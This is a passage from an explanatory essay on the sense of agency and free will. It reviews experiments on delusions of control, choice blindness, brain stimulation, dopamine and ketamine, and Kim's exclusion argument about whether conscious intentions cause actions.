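Delusions of control in schizophrenia are better examples of error. People with these delusions feel that an outside force moves their body or puts thoughts into their head. In a 1989 experiment that Wegner and Wheatley describe, Chris Frith and John Done had people with schizophrenia play a video game in which they sometimes had to correct their own movements. Those who had experiences of alien control corrected fewer errors than other patients when they could not see the results, which suggests that they had poorer internal information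 about what they were doing. The patient's own brain produces the movements without outside interference, so the belief in an outside controller is false. The feeling of being controlled is also wrong if the patient intended the movement, but it is hard to establish whether they did.

The same difficulty affects functional movement disorders, in which people have symptoms such as tremor or jerking that neurologists cannot explain by structural damage. *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue* reports that these patients often feel that the movements are involuntary, and that their SMA and pre-SMA work differently from other people's. Whether the patients are wrong depends on whether the movements are voluntary or only resemble voluntary ones. Tourette syndrome presents a similar problem, because tics are often partly voluntary.

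Under hypnosis, people who hear that their arm is getting lighter may raise it and report that it rose by itself. Wegner and Wheatley suggest that, after following a series of instructions, people come to see the hypnotist's words as the cause of their actions and their own thoughts as only repeating those words. According to *cold control theory*, hypnotised people do intend to raise the arm but are unaware of their intention. If so, they raise it themselves without feeling that they do. Other theorists believe that suggestions can produce the movement without any such intention, which would make the feeling that the arm rose by itself closer to the truth.

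Healthy people who are not under hypnosis can also fail to recognise their own actions. In an experiment by Wegner and Valerie Fuller, participants placed their fingers on "yes" and "no" keys, with a partner's fingers resting on top. They were asked easy questions and tried to answer on the partner's behalf by sensing her unconscious movements and pressing the keys. The partner was an accomplice who did not hear the questions, so any knowledge in the answers came from the participants. They answered 87 per cent of the questions correctly but attributed 37 per cent of the influence to the partner. The experimenters had led them to believe that she could hear the questions, so it was reasonable for them to think she had influenced the answers.

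Dowsers and people who hold a pendulum make a similar mistake without anyone deceiving them. Tiny hand movements produce large swings that are hard to trace back to the hand, so the rod or pendulum seems to move by itself. The pendulum usually swings the way the person expects, especially when she tries to prevent it.

People also overlook many details of actions they do feel they perform. Carota and colleagues describe an experiment in which people traced straight lines on a tablet while the line they saw veered off by up to 10 degrees. They corrected by moving their hand to one side, but reported that it had moved straight ahead. In another experiment, none of 13 people noticed when the researchers changed how far a joystick had to move to shift a cursor a given distance. The participants were right that they were controlling the line or the cursor, but were wrong about, or unaware of,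 the movements they used to do it.

### Urges and evoked movements

In Desmurget's experiment, stimulating the premotor cortex had nearly the opposite effect to stimulating the parietal cortex. Patients moved their mouth or limbs but firmly denied it. Yong describes one man who bent his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, then told the surgeons he had felt nothing. Although he was wrong that his arm had stayed still, he was right not to feel that he was the agent, because the electrode had caused the movement. Fornia and colleagues suggest that patients don't notice such movements because they have no intention to move, so the brain has no prediction to compare with feedback from the arm.

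The results differ again when surgeons stimulate the middle of the frontal lobe. In 1991, Itzhak Fried and colleagues applied current to the SMA. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* explains that a weak current gave patients an urge to move a particular body part, and a stronger current at the same point made the corresponding muscles contract. According to Yong, these urges felt irresistible and seemed to go beyond the patients' own will, whereas Desmurget's parietal patients spoke of "will" or "desire".

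Fried's patients made neither of the two errors, because they felt an urge to move an arm, not that they had moved it. Their experience may even have been accurate, because if the current activated cells that prepare a movement, the patients correctly sensed that a movement was coming, even though the preparation had an artificial cause. The findings are also a reason for caution about Libet's experiment, in which students reported an "urge" or "wanting", because an urge that feels imposed on a person is very different from a decision.

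| Where surgeons applied current | What the body did | What patients reported |
|---|---|---|
| SMA, weak current | Nothing | An urge to move |
| Parietal cortex, weak current | Nothing | A desire to move |
| Parietal cortex, stronger current | Nothing | Having moved |
| Premotor cortex, patient at rest | Moved | Not having moved |
| Premotor cortex, patient already moving | Stopped | Still moving |
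| Somatosensory cortex, patient already moving | Stopped | Having stopped |
| Primary motor cortex | Moved | A movement imposed from outside |

*From Freedom From to Freedom To* reports the last result. It is what one would expect from an accurate sense of agency, since the patients noticed that their bodies moved and that they were not the ones moving them.

Surgery that removes the SMA also suggests that the ability to act and the experience of willing are partly separate. Sjöberg (2021), in *Free will and neurosurgical resections of the supplementary motor area*, reports that patients typically lose, for a time, the ability to start voluntary actions without a prompt from their surroundings, but do not seem to lose their sense of volition.

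### What one chose and why

A person can be right that she chose something but wrong about what she chose or why. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of those trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

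Participants noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps when they happened. The figure rose to about a quarter when the researchers counted everyone who later said that something had seemed wrong. Many of the others gave reasons for the choice they had not made. One man said that he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers compared the explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs and found no clear differences in how emotional, specific or certain they were. They called the failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*.

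Later experiments extended the finding beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall and colleagues asked 180 supermarket customers to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly gave them the rejected one when they sampled their choice again. The customers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), the same research group secretly reversed two of each person's answers to a survey on moral questions, and 69 per cent of the 160 respondents accepted at least one reversed answer as their own.

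Accepting a swap can also affect later choices. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson and colleagues showed people the same pairs of faces a second time. People were more likely to choose a face they had previously rejected if the experimenter had led them to believe they had chosen it.

In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues secretly swapped some of the options people had chosen for ones they had rejected. People detected 80 per cent of the swaps after an interviewer guided them through a detailed recollection of how they had chosen, compared with 33 per cent without this help. So people seem to have more information about their choices than they normally use.

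Choice blindness shows that people can sincerely give a reason that played no part in their choice, but not that the original choice had no reason. The man may have preferred the first woman for her smile, then forgotten her face within seconds because he had no need to remember it. The similarity between the two sets of explanations also does not prove that people invent their reasons in ordinary cases, because a true memory and an invented one can sound equally convincing.

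People can also overlook something that influences their choice. Wegner and Wheatley cite a 1992 experiment in which magnetic pulses over the motor cortex made people more likely to move the finger on the opposite side, especially when they responded quickly. Participants still felt that they were choosing freely, though the researchers did not report in detail how they measured this. A pulse that biases a choice between two arbitrary options leaves most of the action to the person, but she doesn't know why she moved that finger.

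Such influences matter more when the stakes are high. Shepherd describes an experiment in which participants heard, over an intercom, someone apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went to help before the recording ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 per cent of those who thought several others were. Social psychologists believe that people are mostly unaware of such influences. The presence of others is sometimes relevant, since someone else may already be helping. But a participant who stays in her seat because she thinks others are listening, and later says it was because the seizure did not sound serious, is wrong about why she did nothing.

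### Wegner's argument from error

Wegner drew a much broader conclusion from mistakes about agency. His argument runs as follows.

1. People feel that they willed an action when a fitting thought comes just before it and they see no other likely cause.
2. These conditions can be met when the thought did not cause the action, and can fail to be met when the person did act.
3. The feeling therefore comes from a different process from the one that produces the action.
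4. The feeling that conscious thoughts cause actions is therefore an illusion.

The experiments support the second step, and the third is plausible, but the fourth does not follow. A fuel gauge works by a different process from the engine and sometimes sticks, but that does not mean the tank is empty whenever the gauge reads full.

Wegner and Wheatley themselves say at one point that the feeling can indicate that the mind is causing an action, though it is not conclusive. The evidence supports this weaker claim. Elsewhere in the same paper they call the belief that conscious thoughts cause actions "an error". To reach that conclusion, they also need the claim that unconscious processes produce both the thought and the action, and that the thought does nothing. They cite Libet's results in support, but mistakes about who moved a cursor provide no evidence for it. (On whether the thought does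 anything, see "Does a conscious intention help cause the action?" Whether any neural cause would make the feeling illusory is discussed in "Does explaining the feeling explain the choice away?")

As Nahmias (2005) explains, Wegner based his theory on David Hume's account of how people perceive causes in general. Hume argued that when one billiard ball strikes another, we see one movement follow the other but never see the first cause the second. If our failure to see causation were enough to make mental causation an illusion, causation between billiard balls would be an illusion too.

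Shepherd compares the sense of agency with vision. Visual illusions are easy to produce, yet nobody concludes from them that people generally fail to see what is in front of them. Psychologists create these illusions with unusual displays that exploit the way vision normally works. Wegner's experiments similarly depend on accomplices, shared controls and misleading instructions, and most of the more striking errors about agency occur in people with brain damage or electrodes in their brains.

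When the situation is clear, healthy people make few mistakes. In Christensen and Grünbaum's experiment with a machine that lifted people's fingers, participants' judgements about whether they had moved were wrong in only about 3 per cent of trials.

### Why nobody knows the everyday error rate

The comparison with vision is limited because we can check that vision is usually accurate by measuring or touching an object or asking someone else to look. We have no independent record of what caused people's actions in everyday life, and a person whose intention played no part in an action would notice nothing wrong. Wegner says in *The mind's best trick* that experiences of conscious will "frequently" depart from the real causes of action, but without such a record, neither he nor his critics can show whether these errors are common or rare.

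This reply is much weaker for authorship, because a muscle recording or a video can show whether someone moved. But a low overall error rate would not be enough to show that the feeling tracks authorship. Suppose a woman's arm moves 1,000 times in a day. She makes 990 of these movements, and other people or objects cause the other 10. If she feels agency for 970 of her own movements and 5 of the imposed ones, her feeling is wrong for only 2.5% of all the movements but for half of the imposed ones.

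| | Feels agency | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She made the movement | 970 | 20 | 990 |
| Something else moved her arm | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 975 | 25 | 1,000 |

When she feels that she made a movement, she is right 970 times out of 975, or 99.5 per cent of the time. But a feeling that was always present would be right 99 per cent of the time, because people make most of their movements themselves. She also feels agency for half of the imposed movements. When she feels no agency, she is usually wrong, since she made 20 of those 25 movements herself. Laboratory experiments include many more imposed movements than everyday life does, so their error rates don't apply directly to everyday life.

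A fair estimate of the error rate would need a representative sample of ordinary actions, an independent record of what caused each one, and enough cases in which the person was not the cause. People could wear muscle sensors for several weeks and answer occasional questions on their phones about what they had just done. Researchers could add imposed movements using devices that sometimes assist the wearer, such as a powered glove. They would have to ask about the feeling of agency before people had time to work out the answer, and report separately how often people felt it for movements they didn't cause and how often they lacked it for movements they did.

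Researchers can check people's reasons, though less easily than their movements. They could have people make several hundred choices, for instance between flats that differ in rent, size and distance from work, and calculate how much each feature affected their decisions. They could then compare the results with the reasons people gave. This would also show whether people know their reasons better when a choice matters to them.

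### How the errors bear on each sense of choice

The sense of agency tracks authorship fairly well in healthy people when it is clear who is doing what. It is less reliable when several people share control, when the effects of a movement are hard to trace, or when damage or stimulation affects the parietal or premotor cortex. Many apparent failures, such as the anarchic hand and movements produced by an electrode, are not errors, because the person did not author the movement.

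People often give mistaken explanations for their choices, and their confidence is a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct. But they can still respond well to their reasons even when they describe them incorrectly. In the charity experiment by Maoz and colleagues, people nearly always chose the cause they had rated higher, whether or not they could have explained those ratings correctly.

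The errors show that feeling one's conscious thought caused something is not proof that it did, but they don show how often the feeling is wrong. They also don't show whether the feeling of having open alternatives is accurate, because researchers in these experiments had no known set of alternatives to check that feeling against.

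## What do brain chemistry and drugs explain?

A drug changes how cells signal to each other in many brain regions, often for hours, whereas electrodes and magnetic pulses change the activity of one region for a few seconds. A drug can affect what a person chooses, how it feels to choose, or both. If the choice and the feeling change together, the feeling may still track choice. But if a drug makes someone gamble compulsively while she feels fully in control, or makes her own movements feel as if someone else were producing them, the feeling no longer matches what she is doing.

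### Dopamine and glutamate

Two clusters of cells in the midbrain supply most of the brain's dopamine. One, the substantia nigra, sends it mainly to circuits that control movement. In Parkinson's disease these cells die, which weakens the input to the SMA and pre-SMA, and patients find it hard to start movements they intend to make. The other, the nearby ventral tegmental area, sends dopamine to the frontal lobe and to the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain structure important for motivation.

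Dopamine also helps people learn which actions bring rewards. As Ashby (2026) explains in *Sense of agency and decision making*, many dopamine cells respond to the *reward prediction error*, which is the reward a person gets minus the reward she expected. If a gambler expects £10 from a bet and gets £30, the error is +£20 and the cells fire in a burst. If she gets nothing, the error is −£10 and they fire less than usual. The bursts strengthen the association between betting and winning, so she becomes more likely to bet again.

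Glutamate is the main chemical that neurons use to excite each other. One of its receptors, the NMDA receptor, helps connections between neurons grow stronger during learning. The anaesthetic ketamine blocks this receptor. People given low doses stay awake, but their perception and thinking change in ways that resemble the early stages of psychosis.

### Parkinson's patients on and off medication

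Moore, Schneider and colleagues (2010), in *Dopaminergic medication boosts action-effect binding in Parkinson's Disease*, tested nine patients twice on the same day. The patients skipped their overnight and morning doses, did an intentional binding task with a key press and a tone, then took their medication and repeated the task an hour later. Binding rose from 122 ms off medication to 186 ms on it (p = 0.027). Nine healthy people of similar age averaged 92 ms, which did not differ significantly from the patients' result off medication.

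Moore and colleagues conclude that dopamine strengthened the sense of agency. But every patient did the unmedicated session first, so practice or tiredness could have contributed. The researchers found that binding grew slightly during each block of trials, by about the same amount in both sessions, but this can't rule out a change between sessions.

By contrast, Saito, Takahata and colleagues (2017), in *Altered awareness of action in Parkinson's disease*, found that a tone had almost no effect on the judged time of a key press, with either hand, in 19 patients taking their usual medication. In 25 healthy people, the tone pulled the judged time of the press towards it by 64 ms for the right hand and 78 ms for the left. The patients' judged time of the tone still shifted normally towards the press. They were also less likely to accept movements on a screen as their own, even when the screen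 showed their movements accurately. The study did not test anyone off medication, so it can't show what the drugs did, and binding was unrelated to the dose. Still, the result makes it risky to conclude from nine patients that dopamine medication generally increases binding.

### Ketamine

In *Ketamine administration in healthy volunteers reproduces aberrant agency experiences associated with schizophrenia*, Moore, Turner and colleagues (2011) gave 14 volunteers ketamine in one session and a placebo in another, at least a week apart. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew which session used the drug. Binding averaged 45 ms on the placebo and 72 ms on ketamine. In *Time, action and psychosis*, Moore, Cambridge and colleagues (2013) tested another 12 people and again found that ketamine made key presses seem closer to the tones, though the effect was barely significant (one-tailed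 p = 0.048).

Volunteers given ketamine in an earlier study reported feeling less in control, although they should have felt more in control if binding measures agency. One did not feel in control of their muscles, and another felt "as though someone else was controlling my movements". In the 2011 experiment, the volunteers who felt most disconnected from their bodies also showed the largest shift in the perceived time of the key press towards the tone. Moore and colleagues suggest that someone can strongly connect an effect with her action while feeling less like the author of that action. That would fit the other evidence that binding mostly reflects a judgement about causes.

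The average judgements behind these results raise another doubt. The table gives them in milliseconds relative to the real event, and negative numbers mean the judgements were too early.

| Event judged | Parkinson's, off medication | Parkinson's, on medication | Placebo | Ketamine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key press alone | −33 | −69 | 4 | −24 |
| Key press followed by a tone | −3 | −7 | 26 | 28 |
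| Tone alone | −45 | −15 | −14 | −8 |
| Tone after a key press | −137 | −139 | −37 | −28 |

Medication barely changed the times the Parkinson's patients reported for a press and tone that occurred together. Almost all of the increase in binding came from the baseline presses and tones, which occurred alone. Similarly, people on ketamine judged isolated presses to occur 28 ms earlier, but presses followed by a tone only 2 ms later. The drugs may therefore have changed how people time single events rather than how closely they connect an action with its effect.

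Moore and his colleagues pointed out in reply that none of the differences for isolated events was significant in the Parkinson's experiment. In the ketamine experiment, the difference for isolated presses was significant, but they argued that the tone must have had an unusually strong pull, since it brought the judged time of the press back to where it had been on the placebo. The data fit both interpretations.

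Ketamine did not noticeably change what people did in this task. They waited an average of 3.8 seconds before pressing the key, compared with 3.5 on the placebo, a difference that was not significant. If some of them felt that someone else was moving their hand, they were wrong, because they were still pressing the key when they decided to.

### Compulsive gambling and shopping

Dopamine medication can change choices too. *Impulse control disorders and dyskinesias in Parkinson's disease* (Voon, Napier and colleagues, 2017) lists gambling disorder, binge eating, compulsive sexual behaviour and compulsive shopping among its side effects. Parkinson's UK (2025) reports that these behaviours are most strongly linked to *dopamine agonists*, such as ropinirole and pramipexole, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly.

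A drug that helps a patient with Parkinson's disease walk can also distort what she wants, because the disease in its early stages mainly damages the dopamine circuits involved in movement. According to the *overdose hypothesis*, which both Moore and colleagues and Ashby discuss, a dose high enough to restore movement gives the healthier reward circuits too much dopamine.

Parkinson's UK says that estimates of how often this happens vary widely between studies, and that embarrassed patients may not tell their doctors. Moore and colleagues cite a 2006 figure of about 14 per cent of patients on dopamine agonists, while EANpages' *Neural basis of impulse control behaviours in Parkinson's disease* gives up to 20 per cent of patients on dopamine medication. The figure also depends on what counts as a case, because the problem ranges from a mild change in habits to a severe disorder (*The spectrum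 of impulse control behaviours in Parkinson's disease*).

It is much less clear whether these patients feel that they are choosing. *Acting without being in control* (Ricciardi, Haggard and colleagues, 2017) used binding to study this question. According to *Sense of agency and its disturbances* (Moccia, di Luzio and colleagues, 2023), the study compared 19 patients with compulsive behaviours, 19 patients without them and 19 healthy people. The perceived time of key presses shifted further towards the tone in the patients with compulsive behaviours than in either of the other groups. These patients showed no deficit in tests of stopping an action or making decisions for rewards.

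Researchers have interpreted stronger binding in opposite ways. In 2010 Moore and colleagues suggested that an excessive sense of agency might encourage gambling, because the patient sees too close a connection between betting and winning. In the 2016 conference abstract *Volition and action control in Parkinson's disease patients with impulsive-compulsive behaviour disorders*, Ricciardi, Haggard and colleagues concluded that such patients "have a weak experience of their own volitional actions". Because stronger binding has been taken to support both conclusions, we cannot use it to determine what a patient experiences when placing a bet.

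Patients' descriptions would be better evidence. One patient might say that she wanted to bet and felt free to stop. Another might have felt unable to stop, and a third might have felt in control at the time and recognised the problem only after her doctor lowered the dose. The third patient would have felt that she was choosing even though she had become less responsive to reasons. Interviewers would need to ask separately whether patients wanted to bet, felt able to stop and felt that the action was their own. They would also need to speak to patients before and after a change of dose, since people may reinterpret their behaviour once they learn that a drug could have caused it.

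Such a patient still has authorship, and her conscious intention to bet may well help cause the bet. But if she keeps betting despite debts that would once have stopped her, she seems to have lost some of her responsiveness to reasons.

### Can a sense of agency change the next choice?

Most research treats the sense of agency as something the brain produces, but Ashby studies its effects. According to ADDS (Agency Disinhibits the Dopamine System), a theory Ashby and colleagues first proposed in 2024, a greater sense of agency makes more dopamine cells available through a four-step pathway.

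1. Brain areas that estimate how much control a person has send stronger signals through the ventral subiculum, part of the hippocampus.
2. The ventral subiculum excites the nucleus accumbens.
3. The nucleus accumbens inhibits the ventral pallidum, which normally keeps about half of the dopamine cells in the ventral tegmental area silent.
4. With less inhibition, some of the silent cells start firing steadily. They raise the background level of dopamine and can now respond to rewards.

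Suppose 50 of 100 cells are active and an unexpected win makes each of them release one extra unit of dopamine. If a greater sense of agency activates another 20 cells, the same win releases 70 extra units instead of 50. According to the theory, a reward is therefore worth more to someone who feels in control. The effect on losses is smaller because they depend more on other brain systems.

This difference should make people take more risks. Ashby imagines someone who doesn't mind whether she accepts a coin toss that would win her $79 or lose her $48, because the gain is worth +50 to her and the loss −50. If more agency changes these values to +69 and −53, the bet is worth 0.5 × 69 − 0.5 × 53 = +8, and she accepts it.

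Some experiments fit this prediction. In one task, people earn money by pumping up a virtual balloon but lose it all if the balloon bursts. They took more risks when the balloon grew immediately after each click than when it grew half a second later. In a Reno casino, people playing craps placed more bets when they threw the dice themselves than when someone else did, although throwing them does not improve the odds. A mistaken sense of control may therefore affect what people choose next.

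The theory also predicts that people with a greater sense of agency will usually be more willing to wait for a larger reward. In two experiments that Ashby reviews, some participants could make an unpleasant task easier, for instance by switching off a loud noise, but doing so had a significant drawback. Almost none of them used this option, so they did the task under the same conditions as the participants who didn't have it. Yet they later chose larger, delayed rewards more often than those participants did.

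None of this shows that the effect works through dopamine. Ashby mostly argues that if agency raises dopamine, it should change behaviour in the same way as drugs that raise dopamine. But agency and the drugs could have the same effect through different mechanisms. Recordings from rats support part of the pathway, since stimulating the ventral subiculum increased the number of active dopamine cells without making each one fire faster. However, the researchers stimulated the pathway directly and did not vary how much control the rats had.

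Ashby knows of no study that has tested whether dopamine cells respond more to a reward that follows an active choice than to the same reward received without a choice. Researchers could run a direct test in people by combining the balloon task with a drug that blocks dopamine. If immediate feedback made people take more risks on a placebo but not on the drug, dopamine would probably be part of the explanation.

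The predictions for addiction are even less certain. Ashby and Ashby (2026), in *Sense of agency and addiction*, predict that feeling in control will strengthen cravings when someone in recovery returns to a place where she used to take drugs. They suggest increasing her sense of agency in settings such as support groups but reducing it in risky places, for instance by having a sober companion go with her. They know of no direct tests, and their theory implies that reducing her sense of agency would also weaken her self-control.

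Even if ADDS is correct, "agency" in the theory is mostly a person's expectation that her actions will have the results she predicts. This is closer to feeling in control of an outcome than to feeling that she has made a decision. The theory also leaves open whether the conscious feeling of control matters or only the brain's estimate of control, which might be unconscious.

### What a chemical explanation leaves out

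A change in dopamine can explain why a person becomes more ready to act or finds rewards more attractive, but not, by itself, why she chose one option over another. If two patients take the same dose of pramipexole and one gambles while the other buys shoes, we would need to know what each had learned to enjoy and what opportunities were open to her to explain the difference.

The same is true of the accumulator model of the charity experiment by Maoz and colleagues, in which the input to each accumulator represents how much a participant values a cause. If a drug raised both inputs equally, she would decide faster but would have no new reason to prefer one charity. We can explain her choice only if we know which activity represents which cause. Someone with a complete description of the connections in her brain might be able to predict that she would press the left key, but would still have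 to work out what the connections represented to understand that she pressed it because she wanted to help refugees.

The fact that a drug can distort choice also doesn't show that people who haven't taken it don't really choose. Alcohol makes people worse at arithmetic, so arithmetic depends on brain chemistry, but sober people can still add. Similarly, doctors who lower a patient's dose to stop her gambling expect her to respond better to her reasons with less of the drug. Parkinson's medication can also make choice more effective. In the experiment with nine patients, it reduced their average score for movement problems from 27 to 16, which presumably made it easier for them to do what they intended.

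## Does a conscious intention help cause the action?

A lower dose can help a patient act on her intention to stop gambling only if conscious intentions influence actions. *Epiphenomenalism* about intention is the view that everyone's conscious intentions accompany their actions without causing them, as a steam engine's whistle accompanies the journey without moving the train.

The empirical argument that conscious intentions don't help cause actions is that they come too late, because the brain has already started the action. The philosophical argument is that neural events are enough to produce the action, so the intention plays no causal role. The timing evidence mostly concerns intentions to act immediately, and it could differ for different actions. The philosophical argument applies just as much to an intention formed a year ago, so it would still apply even if people always became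 aware of their intentions before any preparation began.

### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim gave the philosophical argument its best-known form, the *exclusion argument*. *My brain made me do it* (List and Menzies, 2017) sets out a version that runs roughly as follows.

1. If an action has a cause, some physical state at the same time is sufficient to produce the action.
2. Mental states depend on physical states but are not identical to them.
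3. If a physical state is sufficient for an effect, nothing distinct from it at the same time also causes that effect, unless the two causes are independent.
4. Therefore mental states, including conscious intentions, do not cause actions.

List and Menzies add the premise that an action is free only if the agent's mental states cause it. It then follows that no actions are free.

Suppose that a woman's intention to open a window causes her to push it. By step 1, some physical state at that moment, presumably including brain activity, is sufficient for the push. By step 2, her intention is distinct from that state, so by step 3 it does not cause the push after all. The exception in step 3 covers cases such as two assassins who happen to shoot the same victim at the same moment. It doesn't apply here because her intention depends on her brain activity.

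Someone could reject step 1 by claiming that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. Some neurons would then fire without a sufficient physical cause, and there is no good evidence that any do. Most replies therefore reject step 2 or step 3.

### Is the intention a brain event?

If the woman's intention is the same thing as the activity in her brain, the two can't be competing causes of her arm's movement, just as Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens can't be competing candidates for the author of *Huckleberry Finn*.

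The usual objection is that different physical states can amount to the same mental state. An octopus may feel pain even though its nervous system is very different from ours, and two people who intend to open a window will not have exactly the same neural activity. So intending to open a window is not a single kind of neural pattern. But each particular intention could still be a particular neural event, just as each banknote is a particular piece of paper or plastic even though money is not a kind of paper or plastic.

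This version of the reply leads to a further problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* illustrates with a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The word she sings has a meaning, but the note breaks the glass because of its acoustic properties. Similarly, the woman's intention might move her arm because of its electrical properties, and the fact that it is an intention to open a window might make no difference.

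List and Menzies have another objection to identifying intentions with brain states. They argue that people can rationally control their intentions but not their brain states, partly because they are seldom aware of their brain states. This is not convincing, because a singer who holds a note controls how fast her vocal cords vibrate, whether or not she knows that they are vibrating.

### Causes as difference-makers

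The soprano could sing a nonsense syllable at the same pitch and volume, and the glass would still break. If the woman had intended to leave the window shut, however, she would not have pushed it. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, use this kind of difference to reject step 3. They draw on an example from the philosopher James Woodward, who also defends mental causation by treating causes as things that make a difference. On their account, one condition makes a difference to an effect if

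- the effect occurs in every relevantly similar situation where the condition is present, and
- the effect does not occur in any relevantly similar situation where the condition is absent.

Suppose that a drug cures an illness at doses of 150 mg or more, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference. "A dose above 50 mg" is too broad to be the cause, because a patient who took 100 mg would not recover, and "a dose of exactly 150 mg" is too narrow, because a patient who took 200 mg would also recover.

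Woodward's example is an experiment in which Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys' parietal cortex. From the neurons' average firing rates, a program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 per cent accuracy. Many different sequences of impulses produce the same average rate, so a monkey could have had the same intention with a slightly different sequence, and it would still have reached for the same target. If it had intended to reach elsewhere, it would have done so. The intention therefore meets both conditions, but the exact sequence meets only the first. List and Menzies conclude that the intention caused the reach, even though the exact sequence was sufficient for it.

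The example shows that the exact sequence is too narrow to be the cause, but not that the cause is mental rather than neural. The average firing rate is also a physical property, and it meets both conditions about as well as the intention does, so a neuroscientist could say that the firing rate caused the reach. If the intention is that broader pattern of activity, it can still be the cause. If it is something further, the example doesn't show whether the intention or the firing rate caused the reach.

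Kim objects that an intention could pass such tests without causing anything. The action may depend on the intention only because the intention depends on a physical property that causes the action. One way to check is to imagine removing the intention while keeping every physical property of the brain the same. The woman would presumably still push the window. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer reply that this test is too strict. If we kept the intention and changed its physical properties, she would normally still push the window, so the same test would make the physical properties irrelevant too.

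The disagreement is partly about what a cause is. For Kim, a cause produces its effect, as one billiard ball sets another moving by striking it. List and Menzies reply that researchers establish causes by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes, and that such experiments don't reveal any additional "oomph". This describes well how scientists test causal claims, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks a successful test is only a sign of causation. Philosophers who prefer this difference-making approach also disagree about its details. Beebee leans toward Woodward's version, while Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, thinks List and Menzies rely too heavily on whether an effect would survive small changes in the underlying physical state.

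The difference-making reply also can't defend conscious causation if the empirical argument succeeds. It addresses competition between the intention and the brain activity that underlies it at the same moment, but not competition from an earlier unconscious process. Suppose such a process produces the intention along one pathway and the movement along another. If someone blocked only the intention, the movement would still happen, so the intention would make no difference to it. List and Menzies accept that experiments have to settle whether an intention makes a difference to a given action.

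### Would neurons lose their power too?

List and Menzies quote Sam Harris, who writes that events in his brain made the choice of coffee over tea for him. The exclusion argument seems to support him, but it also applies to neurons. A neuron fires when charged particles cross its membrane, and countless arrangements of particles count as the same firing. By step 3, the particles would exclude the neuron as a cause, just as the neurons were supposed to exclude the intention. The argument would also exclude storms, earthquakes and infections as causes.

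Some philosophers conclude that the argument must contain a mistake, since nobody doubts that storms damage roofs. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reply that we should not assume storms have causal powers either. They add that even if intentions obviously cause actions, we still have to explain how they can when the physical basis of an intention seems to be enough to cause the action.

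A possible explanation is that the intention's causal powers are part of those of the underlying brain activity. When Gus steps on Lilian's toe, both Gus and his foot hurt her, and they don't compete as causes because the foot is part of Gus. Similarly, the woman's brain activity can cause everything her intention can, along with some details the intention leaves open, such as exactly how her fingers bend. Critics doubt that causal powers can be divided this neatly. But anyone who says that neurons cause actions and intentions don't needs a reason that applies only to intentions, and the exclusion argument does not provide one.

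### Intentions for later

Many actions begin with a plan. For example, Peter decides on Monday to go to Paris on Friday, and on Friday he takes the train. The philosopher Alfred Mele calls an intention to act later *distal* and an intention to act now *proximal*. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* describes Pacherie's similar three-level scheme. A distal intention sets the goal and the main steps towards it. A proximal intention fits the plan to the present situation, for instance by getting Peter to board the train at platform 4. A *motor intention*, which need not be conscious, sets the details of each movement.

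Peter had his plan days before he travelled, so it is hard to dismiss as an explanation he invented afterwards. Libet's argument, by contrast, concerns proximal intentions. But his students also had a relevant distal intention before the first readiness potential (RP) began because, as Deecke noted, they had already agreed to follow the instructions. Cheron and Cebolla (2026), in *The performance of mind*, argue that the late event is therefore awareness of exactly when the movement will start, not the decision to move.

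The students' agreement almost certainly affected what they did. If Libet had asked them to bend a knee and they had agreed, they would have bent a knee. This is a good reason not to say that the brain started their movements without them. It doesn't show that their proximal intentions had any effect, since the earlier plan and an unconscious process that set the timing might together have been enough to cause the movements. It also doesn't show that the plan worked because it was conscious.

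An intention can also affect an action without starting it. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* suggests looking for its role at other stages, and uses an example to show that starting an action is not enough for control. Bill hides in a tree, intending to shoot Joe. The thought makes him so nervous that he trembles, falls and shoots Joe by accident. His intention caused the result he intended, but he had no control over the shot. If Bill had aimed and fired, his intention would also have guided his movements. Philosophers still disagree about how to define this kind of guidance without ruling out cases like Bill's one by one.

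### If-then plans

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studies *implementation intentions*, which are plans of the form "when X happens, I will do Y". Someone who wants to exercise more might decide, "When I get home from work on Tuesday, I will go for a run." To test whether such plans make a difference, researchers typically study people who all have the same goal and have only some of them form a plan.

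In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 such tests in a meta-analysis and found an average effect of d = 0.65, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with a plan did better than about 74 per cent of people without one. A 2013 meta-analysis of physical activity found a smaller effect of 0.31 just after the intervention. In 2024 Sheeran, Gollwitzer and Olivia Listrom analysed 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the type of outcome. Even at 0.27, the average person with a plan would do better than about 61 per cent of those without one.

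Mele argues against the claim that conscious intentions never help to cause actions. One study he cites involved women who wanted to examine their breasts for lumps during the following month. All of those who had written down when and where they would do it reported doing so, compared with 53 per cent of the others. Both groups had the goal, so the difference seems to come from the more specific intention.

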